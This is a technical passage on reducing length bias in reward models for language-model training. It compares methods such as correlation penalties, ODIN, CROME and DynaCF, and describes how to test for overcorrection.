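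Tie training is the easiest method to adapt to contrastive prompting. The developer wrote the prompts, so they have a good idea of which cues to expect, and a content-blind probe can reveal others. The same generator can write a polite and a rude version of each harmful answer. Minimal revision is harder to use for refusals, because turning break-in instructions into a refusal means replacing nearly all the text. It works better when the fault is local, such as a wrong number or one dangerous step in otherwise acceptable advice.

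### When the cue is part of quality

Where longer answers really are more helpful, a remedy that treats all extra length as a cue removes real information about quality.

The correlation penalty shows how this can happen even when the developer's list is sensible. Suppose a response's score is $aq+b\ell$, where $q$ is quality and $\ell$ is length, both scaled to a standard deviation of 1, and the two have a correlation of $c$. The score is uncorrelated with length only if

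$$b=-ac$$

If better answers tend to be longer, with $c=0.5$, the weight on length must be minus half the weight on quality. The reward model would then prefer the shorter of two equally good answers. Zero correlation across a dataset is therefore different from zero effect as Reber and colleagues define it. The scores of a plain model that judged quality perfectly would correlate with length, even though length would have no effect on them by that definition.

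The list of features can make this worse. Ye and colleagues had GPT-4o rate features that include helpfulness and creativity, but penalizing a correlation with helpfulness makes little sense if the pairs should teach helpfulness. Their model's benchmark scores still rose, perhaps because the penalty was mild.

Reber and colleagues found signs of overcorrection in a published reward model that the company NCSOFT had built to remove several biases of an earlier model, including length bias. The improvement on length was smaller when measured by double rewriting than a comparison of average scores suggested, and the new model may have begun to penalize complexity.

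Srivastava and colleagues used several reward models to label pairs for DPO and tested the resulting chatbots on AlpacaEval 2. ODIN, a 2024 method that learns separate rewards for quality and length, reduced the average answer from 3,572 characters with a plain reward model to 1,866, and the win rate from 77.7% to 38.5%. Some of that drop reflects the judge's bias toward long answers, but the length-controlled win rate also fell, from 52.4% to 41.5%. With CROME, answers stayed nearly as long as with the plain model, and the length-controlled win rate rose to 59.9%.

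CROME may perform worse in other areas. On RewardBench 2, it scored 61.8% in mathematics and 31.9% on following precise instructions. Both scores were about 2 points below plain training and 4 to 6 points below RRM. Each of these sections has fewer than 200 questions, so the differences from plain training could be due to chance.

DynaCF has a similar weakness in its editing rules. If shortening an answer deletes a necessary caveat, the margin should change, and the method then wrongly discounts a useful pair. Liu and colleagues guard against this by discarding edits that change too much of the text and, for mathematics and code, requiring edits to keep every number. There is no similarly simple check for tact or harmlessness.

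A developer can test for overcorrection with two small sets of human-checked pairs, one in which the longer response is worse because it is padded and one in which the longer response is better because the shorter one omits something the user needs. Srivastava and colleagues report only pairs in which the shorter answer is correct, so a reward model that always preferred the shorter response would get all of them right.
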